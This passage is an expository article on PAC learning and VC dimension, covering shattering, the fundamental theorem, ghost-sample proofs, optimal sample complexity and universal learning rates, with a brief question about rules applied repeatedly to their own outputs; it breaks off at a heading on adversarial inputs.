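# VC dimension and PAC learnability, and what changes when a predictor generates intermediate steps

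## PAC learning and the VC dimension

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule inferred from a limited number of examples will also hold for new cases. In the simplest setting, the rule answers a yes/no question, such as whether an e-mail is spam or whether a point lies inside a region. A learning algorithm, or learner, receives some inputs with their correct answers and must return a rule that does well on new inputs. The standard mathematical model of this task is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Learning is possible in this model exactly when the candidate rules have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how freely they can label a set of inputs.

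### The PAC model

The model starts from a set X of possible inputs and two labels, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A rule, or hypothesis, is a function from X to the labels. The *hypothesis class* H is a set of rules assumed to contain the true rule. Inputs come at random from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know. The training sample consists of m independent draws from D, each labeled by the true rule. The *error* of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the true rule on a new input drawn from D. Because training and testing share one distribution, a kind of input that rarely appears in the sample usually contributes little to the error.

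*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) gives a small example. Suppose a man has "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner is told that the true rule is a rectangle in the plane of weights and heights, with sides parallel to the axes, but it is not given these four numbers. It also has a list of randomly chosen men, each labeled as medium build or not. A simple learner returns the smallest such rectangle that contains all the positive examples.

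The learner's rectangle lies inside the true one, so it misclassifies only men of medium build close to the border. To work out how many men the learner needs, we mark off a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. (If the whole rectangle has probability less than ε, there is nothing to prove.) If every strip contains a training example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, and the region it misses has probability at most ε. With m training examples, a given strip stays empty with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm/4). The chance that at least one of the four stays empty is therefore at most 4e^(−εm/4), which falls to δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, 480 men are enough, however height and weight vary together in the population.

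In general, a class H is *PAC learnable* if there is a learner that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, when given at least m(ε, δ) examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a rule whose error is at most ε. The number m(ε, δ) must be finite and may depend on H, but the same number must work for every distribution D and every true rule in H. The smallest such number is the *sample complexity* of the class.

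Neither tolerance can be zero in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) points out that a random sample may happen to consist of one input drawn repeatedly, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. Even a representative sample is finite and misses some fine detail of D, so the guarantee also needs the tolerance ε. The definition puts no limit on computing time, and the learner may return a rule from outside H.

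Every finite class is PAC learnable. A rule with error greater than ε agrees with all m training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), so the probability that at least one such rule in H does so is at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules. With m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples, a *consistent learner*, one that returns any rule in H that agrees with the whole sample, therefore has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10⁹ bits can compute. It is finite and hence learnable, though at ε = 0.05 the bound is about 14 billion examples. The rectangles of the previous example form an infinite class, for which this argument gives no bound, yet a few hundred examples were enough. The number of rules is evidently not the right measure of how many examples a class requires.

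So far we have assumed that the true rule is a member of H, which is called the *realizable* case. This is a strong assumption. In the textbook's running example, the learner predicts whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness, but two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different. The *agnostic* case drops the assumption. D becomes a distribution over pairs of an input and a label, so the same input can carry different labels, and the error of a rule is the probability that it gets the label of a random pair wrong. No learner can guarantee a small error in this case, since even the best predictor, which chooses the likelier label for each input, may often be wrong. The learner has to come within ε of the best rule in H instead. If that rule errs on 20 percent of inputs and ε is 5 percent, an error of 25 percent counts as success. This requires a larger sample,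 which grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class may contain infinitely many rules and still label a given finite set of inputs in only a few ways. A class *shatters* a set of d inputs if its rules produce all 2^d possible labellings of that set. On a shattered set, the labels of some inputs do not rule out any labelling of the rest, because the class contains a rule that fits each way of completing the labelling. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

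One can prove that a class has VC dimension d by finding one set of d inputs that it shatters and showing that it shatters no set of d + 1 inputs. The second step must cover every set of that size, but larger sets need no separate check because a class that shatters a set also shatters every subset of it.

**Thresholds on a line.** The rule h_a labels a number x with 1 if x < a and with 0 otherwise. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it a lies. Two points c₁ < c₂ cannot get the labels (0, 1), because any threshold that gives c₁ the label 0 also gives c₂ the label 0. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there is a rule for every real number. A consistent learner needs at most ln(2/δ)/ε examples, rounded up, which is 106 for the tolerances used above.

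**Intervals.** Each rule labels the points in one interval 1 and all other points 0. These rules can produce all four labellings of two points. Any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one, so no rule produces the labelling (1, 0, 1), and the VC dimension is 2. Blumer and colleagues extend the argument to unions of at most s intervals, whose VC dimension is 2s. On 2s + 1 points, the alternating labelling that begins and ends with 1 would need s + 1 separate intervals. With no limit on the number of intervals, the VC dimension is infinite.

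**Half-planes.** Each rule divides the plane with a straight line and labels one side 1 and the other 0. Three points at the corners of a triangle can get all eight labellings, since a line can cut off any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. Three points in a row can't, because no line separates the middle one from both ends. No set of four points can get all sixteen labellings. *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (2014) divides the cases by the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the points. If one point lies within the hull of the other three, it can't be labelled 0 while they are labelled 1, because a half-plane that contains the three also contains their hull. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross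 and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3.

In d-dimensional space the corresponding rules are linear thresholds, which assign label 1 if w·x + b ≥ 0, for some vector of weights w and some offset b. Their VC dimension is d + 1. Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, treats the offset as one more weight by giving every point an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Any d + 2 points are then vectors in d + 1 dimensions, so some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to the zero vector. The extra coordinate forces the coefficients to sum to zero, so some are positive and some negative. If a threshold gave label 0 to the points with negative coefficients and 1 to the rest, the same combination of its scores w·x + b would be strictly positive. But that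 combination must be zero, so no set of d + 2 points can be shattered. The VC dimension is at least d + 1 because the origin and the d unit vectors along the axes form a shattered set.

In the class of finite sets of natural numbers, each rule assigns 1 to the numbers on a finite list and 0 to all others. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) takes the set {1, …, n} for an arbitrary n. Every subset of it is finite and so belongs to the class, which means that the class shatters the set. Since this holds for every n, the VC dimension is infinite. The class is therefore not PAC learnable, even though each list is a simple object and there are only countably many of them, fewer than there are thresholds on the real line.

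In several of these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters: one for a threshold, two for the ends of an interval, four for the sides of a rectangle (whose VC dimension is indeed 4). That is a coincidence of the examples. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, presents a counterexample due to E. Levin and J. S. Denker in which one parameter is enough for infinite VC dimension. The rule with parameter α labels a real number x with 1 if sin(αx) > 0 and with 0 otherwise. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, up to 10^(−n), and choose any labels for them. Then set

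α = π(1 + the sum of 10^i over all i for which the point 10^(−i) is to have label 0).

This works because, at the point x = 10^(−j), the terms of αx/π with i > j are multiples of 10, which shift the sine by whole periods and leave its value unchanged. The term with i = j is present only if the desired label is 0. It adds exactly 1, or half a period, and so flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to a positive amount below 1/9, too little to change the sign again. For the labels 1, 0, 1 on the first three points, the formula gives α = 101π. The values of αx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive.

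The sine class gets all its flexibility from the unlimited precision of α, which can store a label in each decimal digit. Burges notes that the class still cannot shatter four equally spaced points; for example, no α gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0, 1. Its VC dimension is nevertheless infinite, because that requires only that it shatter at least one set of every finite size.

### Where the ideas came from

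The VC dimension is older than the PAC model. By Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of an event over many independent trials approaches its probability. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when a single sample gives frequencies close to the probabilities for every event in a class at once. This applies to learning when the events are the mistakes of the different rules. If convergence is uniform, whichever rule the learner picks will do well in general if it does well on the sample. Their central tool was the *growth function*, the largest number of different labellings that a class produces on m inputs. It is m + 1 for rays on a line and 2^m, the maximum, for the open subsets of an interval. They proved that the growth function of any class either equals 2^m for every m or is at most m^k + 1 for some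 fixed k.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that they already explained in the note's introduction that they wanted a uniform law in order to construct learning algorithms. Learning machines were then a popular subject at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow. Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined the growth function in the note but did not yet spell out the dimension.

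Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached learning from the theory of computation and asked which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. His learner sees random positive examples from an arbitrary distribution and can also query an oracle that knows the concept. He uses one parameter, h, in place of ε and δ, and requires the error and the probability of failure each to be at most 1/h. The learner must also run in polynomial time, which limits computation rather than the number of examples. Valiant observed that if secure ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable in his sense, however many examples are available, because learning them would break the cipher.

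Blumer and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They extended Valiant's model from Boolean formulas to regions of Euclidean space and analyzed the number of examples separately from the computing time. They proved that, if computing time is ignored, a class that meets a mild technical condition is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

In all of this work, the learner's rule labels an input once. When the inputs are strings of bits, the label, itself a bit, can be appended to the string and the same rule applied to the longer string, for T rounds. The last bit is still a yes/no function of the original string, but this function can be much more complex than the rule that produced it. These T-round functions form a class with its own VC dimension. A learner might see only the original strings and the last bits, or it might also see every bit in between. If a class of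 rules is learnable for a single application, how much of that guarantee still holds when the rule is applied repeatedly to its own output?

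## Why finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient

The result of Blumer and colleagues, that a class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, now goes by the name of the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning*. Modern versions state it as a list of conditions that stand or fall together. Two of them concern *empirical risk minimisers*, learners that return a rule in H with the fewest mistakes on the training sample. If some rule in H makes no mistakes on it, such a learner is simply a consistent learner. For any class H that meets a technical condition on measurability, the following are equivalent:

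1. H has finite VC dimension.
2. H has the *uniform convergence* property: for every ε and δ there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of mistakes that each rule in H makes on the sample lies within ε of its error. The same sample size works for all distributions.
3. Every empirical risk minimiser is an agnostic PAC learner for H.
4. H is agnostic PAC learnable.
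5. Every consistent learner is a PAC learner for H in the realizable case.
6. H is PAC learnable in the realizable case.

Most of the implications between these conditions have short proofs. Under uniform convergence, a learner can safely pick a rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Such a rule always exists, because the number of mistakes on m examples is a whole number between 0 and m. An agnostic learner also works in the realizable case, where the best rule has error zero. The two harder steps are proving that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence and that infinite VC dimension rules out PAC learning. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, give a complete proof along these lines for the agnostic case.

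By the theorem, if any learner succeeds on a class, so does every learner that merely fits the data, though it may need more examples. The theorem counts any function from samples to rules as a learner, including functions that no computer can evaluate. Kattermann and Krapp (2026) note in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem* that the equivalence between finite VC dimension and learnability fails once learners must be computable, and that versions of it hold if an "effective" VC dimension replaces the ordinary one.

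### Counting labellings

For a finite class, we bounded the chance that one bad rule fits the sample and multiplied by the number of rules. This bound is useless when there are infinitely many rules. But two rules that give the same labels to all the inputs under consideration are interchangeable, so it should be enough to count labellings, as the growth function π(m) does for m inputs. If H has VC dimension d, then by definition π(m) is smaller than 2^m for every m > d, and it turns out to be far smaller when m is much larger than d.

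The *Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma* states that a class of VC dimension d satisfies

π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of m. For m ≥ d ≥ 1 the sum is at most (em/d)^d. Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the lemma independently and for different purposes. As Krapp and Wirth report, Perles's name comes from a remark in Shelah's paper.

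One proof uses induction to establish the stronger statement that, on a finite set A of inputs, H produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets of A that H shatters, counting the empty set as shattered. If A is empty, both numbers are 1. Otherwise, assume the statement holds for every class on sets with one input fewer than A, and pick an input x in A. Each labelling that H produces on the other inputs extends to A in two ways if x can then get either label, and in one way otherwise. The number of labellings of A is therefore the number of labellings of the other inputs plus the number N of those that extend in two ways.

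By assumption, the number of labellings of the other inputs is at most the number of shattered subsets that leave out x. The rules in H whose labels on the other inputs extend to x in both ways produce N labellings of those inputs, so by assumption they shatter at least N sets B of the other inputs. H shatters each such B together with x, because every labelling of B occurs with both labels of x. All these larger sets contain x, so we have counted no set twice, and the statement holds for A. The lemma follows because, if the VC dimension is d, no shattered subset has more than d elements, and a set of m inputs has C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) subsets that small.

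A set of 100 inputs has 2^100 conceivable labellings, about 1.3 × 10^30. The lemma limits a class of VC dimension 3, such as the half-planes, to at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 of them. (The simpler bound (em/d)^d gives about 744,000.) No smaller bound holds for every such class, since the class of all rules that label at most three inputs 1 has VC dimension 3 and produces exactly 166,751 labellings. The growth function doubles with each further input up to m = d, and after that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d.

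### From few labellings to small error

A consistent learner can fail only if the sample S admits a *bad rule*, one that agrees with all m examples but has error above ε. We cannot directly sum the probability of this over the labellings of S, because a rule's labels on S do not determine its error, which depends on its values on all of X.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by imagining a second, "ghost" sample S′ of m further examples, which the learner never sees and which stands in for the distribution. If S admits a bad rule, that rule makes more than εm mistakes on S′ on average. By Chebyshev's inequality, it makes at least εm/2 mistakes with probability at least 1/2, as long as m ≥ 8/ε. Hence the probability that S admits a bad rule is at most twice the probability that some rule in H makes no mistakes on S and at least εm/2 mistakes on S′. This second event involves only the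 labels of the 2m inputs in S and S′.

Next we arrange the two samples as m pairs, each with one example from S and one from S′, and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. All 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swaps do not change the probability of the event. We can therefore hold the 2m examples fixed and let only the coins vary. Suppose a single labelling of these inputs has k mistakes, with k ≥ εm/2. The rule makes no mistakes on S only if all k end up in S′. This is impossible if some pair contains two mistakes. Otherwise the mistakes are in k different pairs, and the coin for each of those pairs must put its mistake in S′, which has probability 2^(−k), at most 2^(−εm/2).

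At this point the union bound works, since H produces at most π(2m) labellings on the 2m inputs. The probability that S admits a bad rule is at most

2 · (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

The middle factor grows like a power of m and the last one shrinks exponentially, so the product falls below any δ once m is large enough. The product doesn't depend on the distribution or the true rule, so every consistent learner is a PAC learner for H.

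For half-planes, with an error of at most 5 percent and 99 percent confidence, the bound first drops below δ at m = 1,697. Half-planes can then label the two samples together in at most about 29 billion ways. For each labelling, the chance that the learner's sample contains none of its mistakes is less than 2 in 10 trillion.

In the agnostic case, even the best rule may make mistakes, so the proof has to compare frequencies. Krapp and Wirth use the same coin flips. For a fixed labelling, the difference between the mistake rates on S′ and S is an average of m terms, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, and a swap reverses the sign of its term. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, shows that the difference exceeds ρ in size with probability at most 2e^(−mρ²/2). From this and the union bound over π(2m) labellings, Krapp and Wirth derive that the largest gap between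 sample error and true error, over all rules in H, is on average at most

(6 + 2√(ln π(2m))) / √(2m).

When d is finite, the lemma implies that ln π(2m) grows only logarithmically in m, so the whole expression tends to zero. For d = 3 and m = 100,000 it is about 0.04. Since the gap is never negative, a small average makes a large gap improbable, which is uniform convergence.

An empirical risk minimiser then succeeds for a simple reason. Suppose every rule's mistake rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its error. The returned rule has an error at most ε/2 above its own sample rate. This rate is no higher than that of the best rule in H, which in turn is at most ε/2 above the best rule's error. So the learner comes within ε of the best rule. (If no single rule is best, one whose error is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value does as well.)

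### The measurability condition

The ghost-sample argument assigns a probability to the event that some rule in H fits S and fails on S′. If H is uncountable, that event may not have one. *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) shows how badly the argument can fail. Under the continuum hypothesis, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let H contain the initial segments of this order and the whole interval. These sets are nested, like thresholds, so the VC dimension is 1.

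Suppose inputs come uniformly from the interval and the true rule labels all of them 1. One consistent learner returns the shortest initial segment containing every number in the sample. This segment is countable, so it has probability zero under the uniform distribution. The learner's rule is therefore wrong on a new input with probability 1, no matter how many examples the learner has seen.

The proof already fails for a single training example x and a single ghost example y. The event in question is that some segment contains x but not y, which means that x precedes y in the new order. Only countably many x precede any fixed y, which suggests that the event has probability 0. However, for any fixed x, all but countably many y come after it, which suggests probability 1. Because these two values conflict, the event has no probability.

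Krapp and Wirth call a class *well-behaved* if this cannot happen. Each rule must be measurable, and, at least for large m, so must two functions of the samples: the largest gap over H between sample error and true error, and the largest gap over H between the error rates on two samples. They note that most classes that arise in applications are well-behaved. They also use model theory to prove learnability for a family of classes that includes neural networks with the usual activation functions. Their proof that infinite VC dimension prevents learning does not assume that the class is well-behaved.

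In the realizable case, a weaker condition is enough. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, observes that the proof integrates only over the bad event, so this event can differ from a measurable set by a set of probability zero. This holds whenever the inputs and the parameters that describe the rules range over reasonable spaces, such as Euclidean ones, and the label depends measurably on both together. Gupta also constructs a class that satisfies the weaker condition but not the stronger requirement that the largest gap be Borel measurable, and has checked the main results in the proof language Lean.

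Ben-David's class is still learnable, even though not every consistent learner succeeds on it. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) proves that under Martin's axiom, which follows from the continuum hypothesis, every class of Borel sets with finite VC dimension has a consistent learner that succeeds. This result covers Ben-David's class because each of its sets is either countable or the whole interval, and is therefore Borel.

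### Why infinite VC dimension rules out learning

To see why finite VC dimension is necessary, take the class of finite sets of natural numbers, which shatters {1, …, n} for every n. Suppose someone claims that a learner needs only 100 examples. We test it on the numbers from 1 to 200, drawn uniformly, and choose their labels by 200 coin flips. Some rule in the class produces whatever labels come up, so the problem is realizable. In 100 draws with replacement, the learner sees about 79 different numbers on average. The sample contains no information about the labels of the other 121, so the learner gets half of them wrong on average, and its expected error is about 30 percent.

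Suppose H has infinite VC dimension, and fix a learner and a sample size m. H shatters some set of 2m inputs. Let D be uniform on this set, and label each input by a fair coin flip. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. However the learner computes its prediction on an unseen input, the prediction is right with probability 1/2, so the learner's expected error is at least 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. This is an average over all 2^(2m) labellings, so for at least one of them the expected error over random samples is at least 1/4. Since H shatters the set, some rule in H produces that labelling.

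An expected error of 1/4 means that large errors can't be very rare, because the error never exceeds 1. If the error exceeds 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most (1 − p)/8 + p. For this to reach 1/4, p has to be at least 1/7. So for ε = 1/8 and any δ below 1/7, m examples are too few. Since m was arbitrary, the class is not PAC learnable.

The order of the choices matters because we picked the distribution after fixing the number of examples. With 1,000 draws instead of 100, a learner that memorizes labels would have seen nearly all of the 200 numbers and would do very well, so we would have to move to a set of 2,000. Each of these problems is learnable on its own, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

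### How many examples a class requires

A variant of the coin-flip argument gives a lower bound for classes of finite VC dimension d. Take d shattered inputs, put probability 1 − 8ε on one of them and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1. Most examples are then copies of the common input, so the learner gets no new information from them. With m = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, only (d − 1)/4 fall on rare inputs on average, so at least half of the rare inputs usually remain unseen. These unseen inputs have total probability at least 4ε, and guessing their labels gives an error of about 2ε. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) cites a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε), due to Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100.

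The confidence requirement adds a separate lower bound on the number of examples. If two rules agree on one input and disagree on another whose probability is just above ε, a sample of m examples misses the second input with probability about (1 − ε)^m, and the learner then cannot tell which rule is true. Blumer and colleagues showed that reducing this probability to δ takes at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples.

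Together, the two bounds imply a sample complexity of at least order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. The ghost-sample proof gives an upper bound of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε for consistent learners. The extra factor ln(1/ε) comes from the union bound over the labellings. With m of order d/ε, the number of labellings (2em/d)^d is roughly (1/ε)^d, and its logarithm is d ln(1/ε).

A better proof would not remove this factor for *proper* learners, which must return a rule in H. For example, suppose there are k + 1 inputs and H consists of the rules that label exactly one of them 1, so its VC dimension is 1. The input with label 1 has probability zero, and the other k inputs are equally likely, with 1/k slightly above ε. All the examples then have label 0. A proper learner has to label some input 1, and unless it picks the correct one, its rule errs with probability 1/k, which exceeds ε. To be confident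 of picking correctly, it needs to have seen nearly all of the k inputs. As in the coupon collector's problem, seeing all of them takes about k ln k random draws, or (1/ε) ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.05 and k = 19, the average is 67 draws. A learner that can return a rule outside H can label everything 0 and have zero error.

No learner that avoids the logarithm for general classes was known until 2015. Hans Simon had earlier replaced the logarithm with a function that grows extremely slowly, using a majority vote among consistent rules, each trained on its own independent part of the data. Hanneke removed the factor entirely by letting the parts overlap. His algorithm cuts the sample into four quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ and calls itself three times on S₀, with call i carrying along the two quarters other than S₀ and Sᵢ. When the part still to be divided has at most three examples, a consistent learner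 trains on it and on everything carried along. The output is the majority vote of all the resulting rules, of which there are 243 for a sample of 1,024 examples.

Let h₁ be the majority vote of the rules from the first call. The overlap limits how often h₁ and a rule from another call are wrong together. None of the first call's rules was trained on S₁, so the number n of examples in S₁ that h₁ gets wrong is roughly m/4 times the error of h₁. The rules from the other two calls were all trained on S₁ and are correct on these n examples. By the ordinary bound for consistent learners, applied only to the region where h₁ is wrong, their error rate within that region is at most of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. Multiplying this by the error of h₁ bounds the probability that h₁ and another rule are both wrong. Since n is roughly proportional to m times the error of h₁, the product is at most of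 order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/m.

The logarithm now contains n/d instead of m/d. By induction, the error of h₁ is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m, so n is of order d + ln(1/δ), and the logarithm no longer grows with the sample size. Whenever the overall vote is wrong, at least one of the three partial votes is wrong, and so are at least a quarter of the rules from the other two calls. If we pick a partial vote at random and then a random rule from the other two calls, both are therefore wrong with probability at least 1/12. The error of the overall vote is thus at most twelve times the average probability that both members of such a pair are wrong.

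This settles the sample complexity of PAC learning in the realizable case for every class with at least three rules and finite VC dimension d:

m(ε, δ) = Θ((d + ln(1/δ))/ε).

The symbol Θ means that, for small ε and δ, the sample complexity lies between two constant multiples of the expression, and the constants do not depend on the class. The formula also holds for the T-round functions if d is the VC dimension of the class they form. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, use it this way when the learner sees only the original strings and the last bits. They add that the formula does not cover a learner that also sees the intermediate bits, because those are missing at test time.

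Simpler learners have since turned out to be optimal as well. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proves this for bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains a consistent learner on random subsamples and takes a majority vote, and a logarithmic number of subsamples is enough. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, describe research on still simpler methods, including a majority vote among only three consistent rules.

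For half-planes with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (3 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 152, times an unspecified constant. The bounds with explicit constants are more informative. The confidence bound shows that at least 88 examples are necessary, and 1,697 are enough for any consistent learner. Hanneke's guarantee for the majority vote, with its constant of 1,800, requires about 378,000. With these constants, it would become stronger than the guarantee for consistent learners only at sample sizes beyond 2^3000. Hanneke acknowledges that the constants are large and expects that reducing them by much more than a factor of ten would take a different analysis. The optimal rate describes how the requirement grows, but the older bound is more useful for realistic sample sizes. This doesn't mean that the vote itself performs worse, since both numbers are only upper bounds.

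In the agnostic case, the corresponding formula is

m(ε, δ) = Θ((d + ln(1/δ))/ε²).

For the same half-planes and tolerances this is about 3,040 times another unspecified constant. Tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.005 increases the expression a hundredfold, compared with tenfold in the realizable case. The two versions of the swapping argument show why. In the realizable case, one mistake is enough to reject a rule, and the chance that a bad rule makes none shrinks like 2^(−εm/2). To tell a rule with 25 percent error from one with 20 percent, the learner has to estimate frequencies, and the chance of being misled shrinks only like e^(−mε²/2). Outside the realizable case, the simplest learner, empirical risk minimisation, is already optimal. Ben-David and colleagues recall that sharper bounds, which Michel Talagrand proved in 1994 with a technique called chaining, remove the logarithm for this learner.

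Noisy labels, such as two identical papayas of which only one is tasty, are not the only cause of the square in 1/ε². Ben-David and colleagues study the case in which every input has a fixed correct label but the true rule may lie outside H. The number of examples needed then depends on the *diameter* of H, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If the diameter is infinite, as it is for half-planes, the number needed still grows at least like 1/ε². If the diameter is a finite number K, a learner that memorizes the labels it has seen and uses an empirical risk minimiser for all other inputs can succeed with a number of examples that grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed d and δ, this number increases with the cube root of K, and for some classes no learner can do substantially better.

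## What infinite VC dimension leaves possible, and tasks that need another dimension

Infinite VC dimension rules out a single sample size that works for every distribution and every true rule, but a learner may still succeed if the number of examples can depend on the true rule or the input distribution. The theorem also assumes random inputs and two labels. Tasks with adversarial inputs or more than two labels need other dimensions, and for some tasks no dimension determines whether learning is possible.

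### Sample sizes that depend on the true rule

The class of finite sets of natural numbers has infinite VC dimension, but a very simple learner can learn any set in it. The learner returns the set of all numbers it has seen with label 1. Every number in this set is correct, so the learner errs only on numbers in the true set that are missing from the sample. Suppose the true set has k numbers. If the sample contains each of them whose probability is at least ε/k, the missing ones have total probability below ε. Each number with probability at least ε/k is absent from m examples with probability at most e^(−εm/k), so (k/ε) ln(k/δ) examples are enough for any distribution. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,382 examples for a set of ten numbers and about 230,000 for a set of a thousand.

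But the learner doesn't know k, so it can't tell when it has seen enough examples. Learning with a sample size that may depend on the true rule, but not on the distribution, is called *non-uniform learning*. Benedek and Itai proved in 1994 that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a union of countably many classes of finite VC dimension, as Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. The finite sets qualify because, for each k, the sets with at most k elements form a class of VC dimension k.

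To learn such a union, we first arrange the classes so that each contains the one before. Given m examples, the learner picks the largest k for which m examples guarantee error at most 1/k with confidence at least 1 − 1/k on the k-th class, and returns a rule from that class consistent with the examples. Once m is large enough, the k-th class contains the true rule, and the ordinary PAC guarantee applies from then on. Conversely, any class with a non-uniform learner is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. For each n, we collect the rules for which n examples bring the learner's error down to at most 1/8 with probability at least 9/10. By the coin-flip argument, each collection has finite VC dimension. Every rule in the class belongs to the collection for some n, and there are only countably many values of n.

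The class of *all* sets of natural numbers is not such a union. Suppose it were the union of classes H₁, H₂ and so on. We can divide the natural numbers into consecutive blocks, where the i-th block has one more number than the VC dimension of Hᵢ. Then Hᵢ doesn't shatter the i-th block, so that block has a labelling that no rule in Hᵢ produces. Together, these labellings define a set of natural numbers that belongs to none of the classes.

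One can also let the sample size depend on the input distribution but require the same size to work for every true rule. *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability* shows that the error can then fall exponentially only if the class is finite.

### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

A still weaker criterion fixes both the distribution and the true rule and measures how the expected error falls as the sample grows. Practitioners draw learning curves this way, by training on more and more data from one source. Under mild conditions, some learner brings the error to zero for every distribution and every measurable rule. On the natural numbers, the learner only has to memorize labels, because the probability that a new number is absent from the sample tends to zero. The remaining question is how fast the error can fall.

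Bousquet and colleagues found that there are only three answers. For every class with at least three rules (and a mild measurability condition), exactly one of these holds:

- The best rate is *exponential*: the expected error is at most Ce^(−cm).
- The best rate is *linear*: the expected error is at most C/m.
- The rate is *arbitrarily slow*: for every learner and every function that tends to zero, there is a distribution on which the learner's error infinitely often stays above that function, up to constants.

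The constants C and c may depend on the distribution and the true rule, which is what separates these *universal* rates from PAC guarantees.

The rate depends on whether the class has certain infinite trees. In a *mistake tree*, or Littlestone tree, each node has an input and two branches below it, one for label 1 and one for label 0. For every finite path down from the root, the class must contain a rule that gives each input on the path the label of the branch taken. If the class has no mistake tree of infinite depth, its rate is exponential. If it has one, the rate depends on a second kind of tree, the VC-Littlestone or VCL tree. Its root has one input, each node on the next level has two, then three, and so on, and every node has a branch for each labelling of its inputs. Each path therefore passes through larger and larger shattered sets. The rate is linear if the class has no infinite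 VCL tree and arbitrarily slow if it has one.

| Class | VC dimension | Universal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | 1 | exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | linear |
| Subsets of a single block, with blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3, … | infinite | exponential |
| Real thresholds together with the block class | infinite | linear |
| All sets of natural numbers | infinite | arbitrarily slow |

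For thresholds on the natural numbers, a label of 0 at x means that the threshold is at most x. Only finitely many rules remain, so the tree must end below that branch. On the real line, there is always another number between the largest one labeled 1 and the smallest one labeled 0, so the tree can go on forever. In the block class, each rule picks one block, labels any subset of it 1 and labels everything else 0. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite, but one positive example reveals the block and leaves finitely many rules.

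If the true rule is a fixed finite set of natural numbers, a learner that returns the positive examples has exponentially small error, since it misses a number of probability p with probability (1 − p)^m. Yet by the theorem of Bousquet and colleagues, the class of finite sets is learnable only at arbitrarily slow rates. They call a distribution realizable if rules in the class come arbitrarily close to zero error, even when no rule reaches it. Large finite sets approximate the even numbers in this sense, so the learner must also handle infinite sets.

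Universal rates also depend more on the choice of learner than PAC rates do. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class that can be learned at an exponential rate, but on which some consistent learners improve arbitrarily slowly.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

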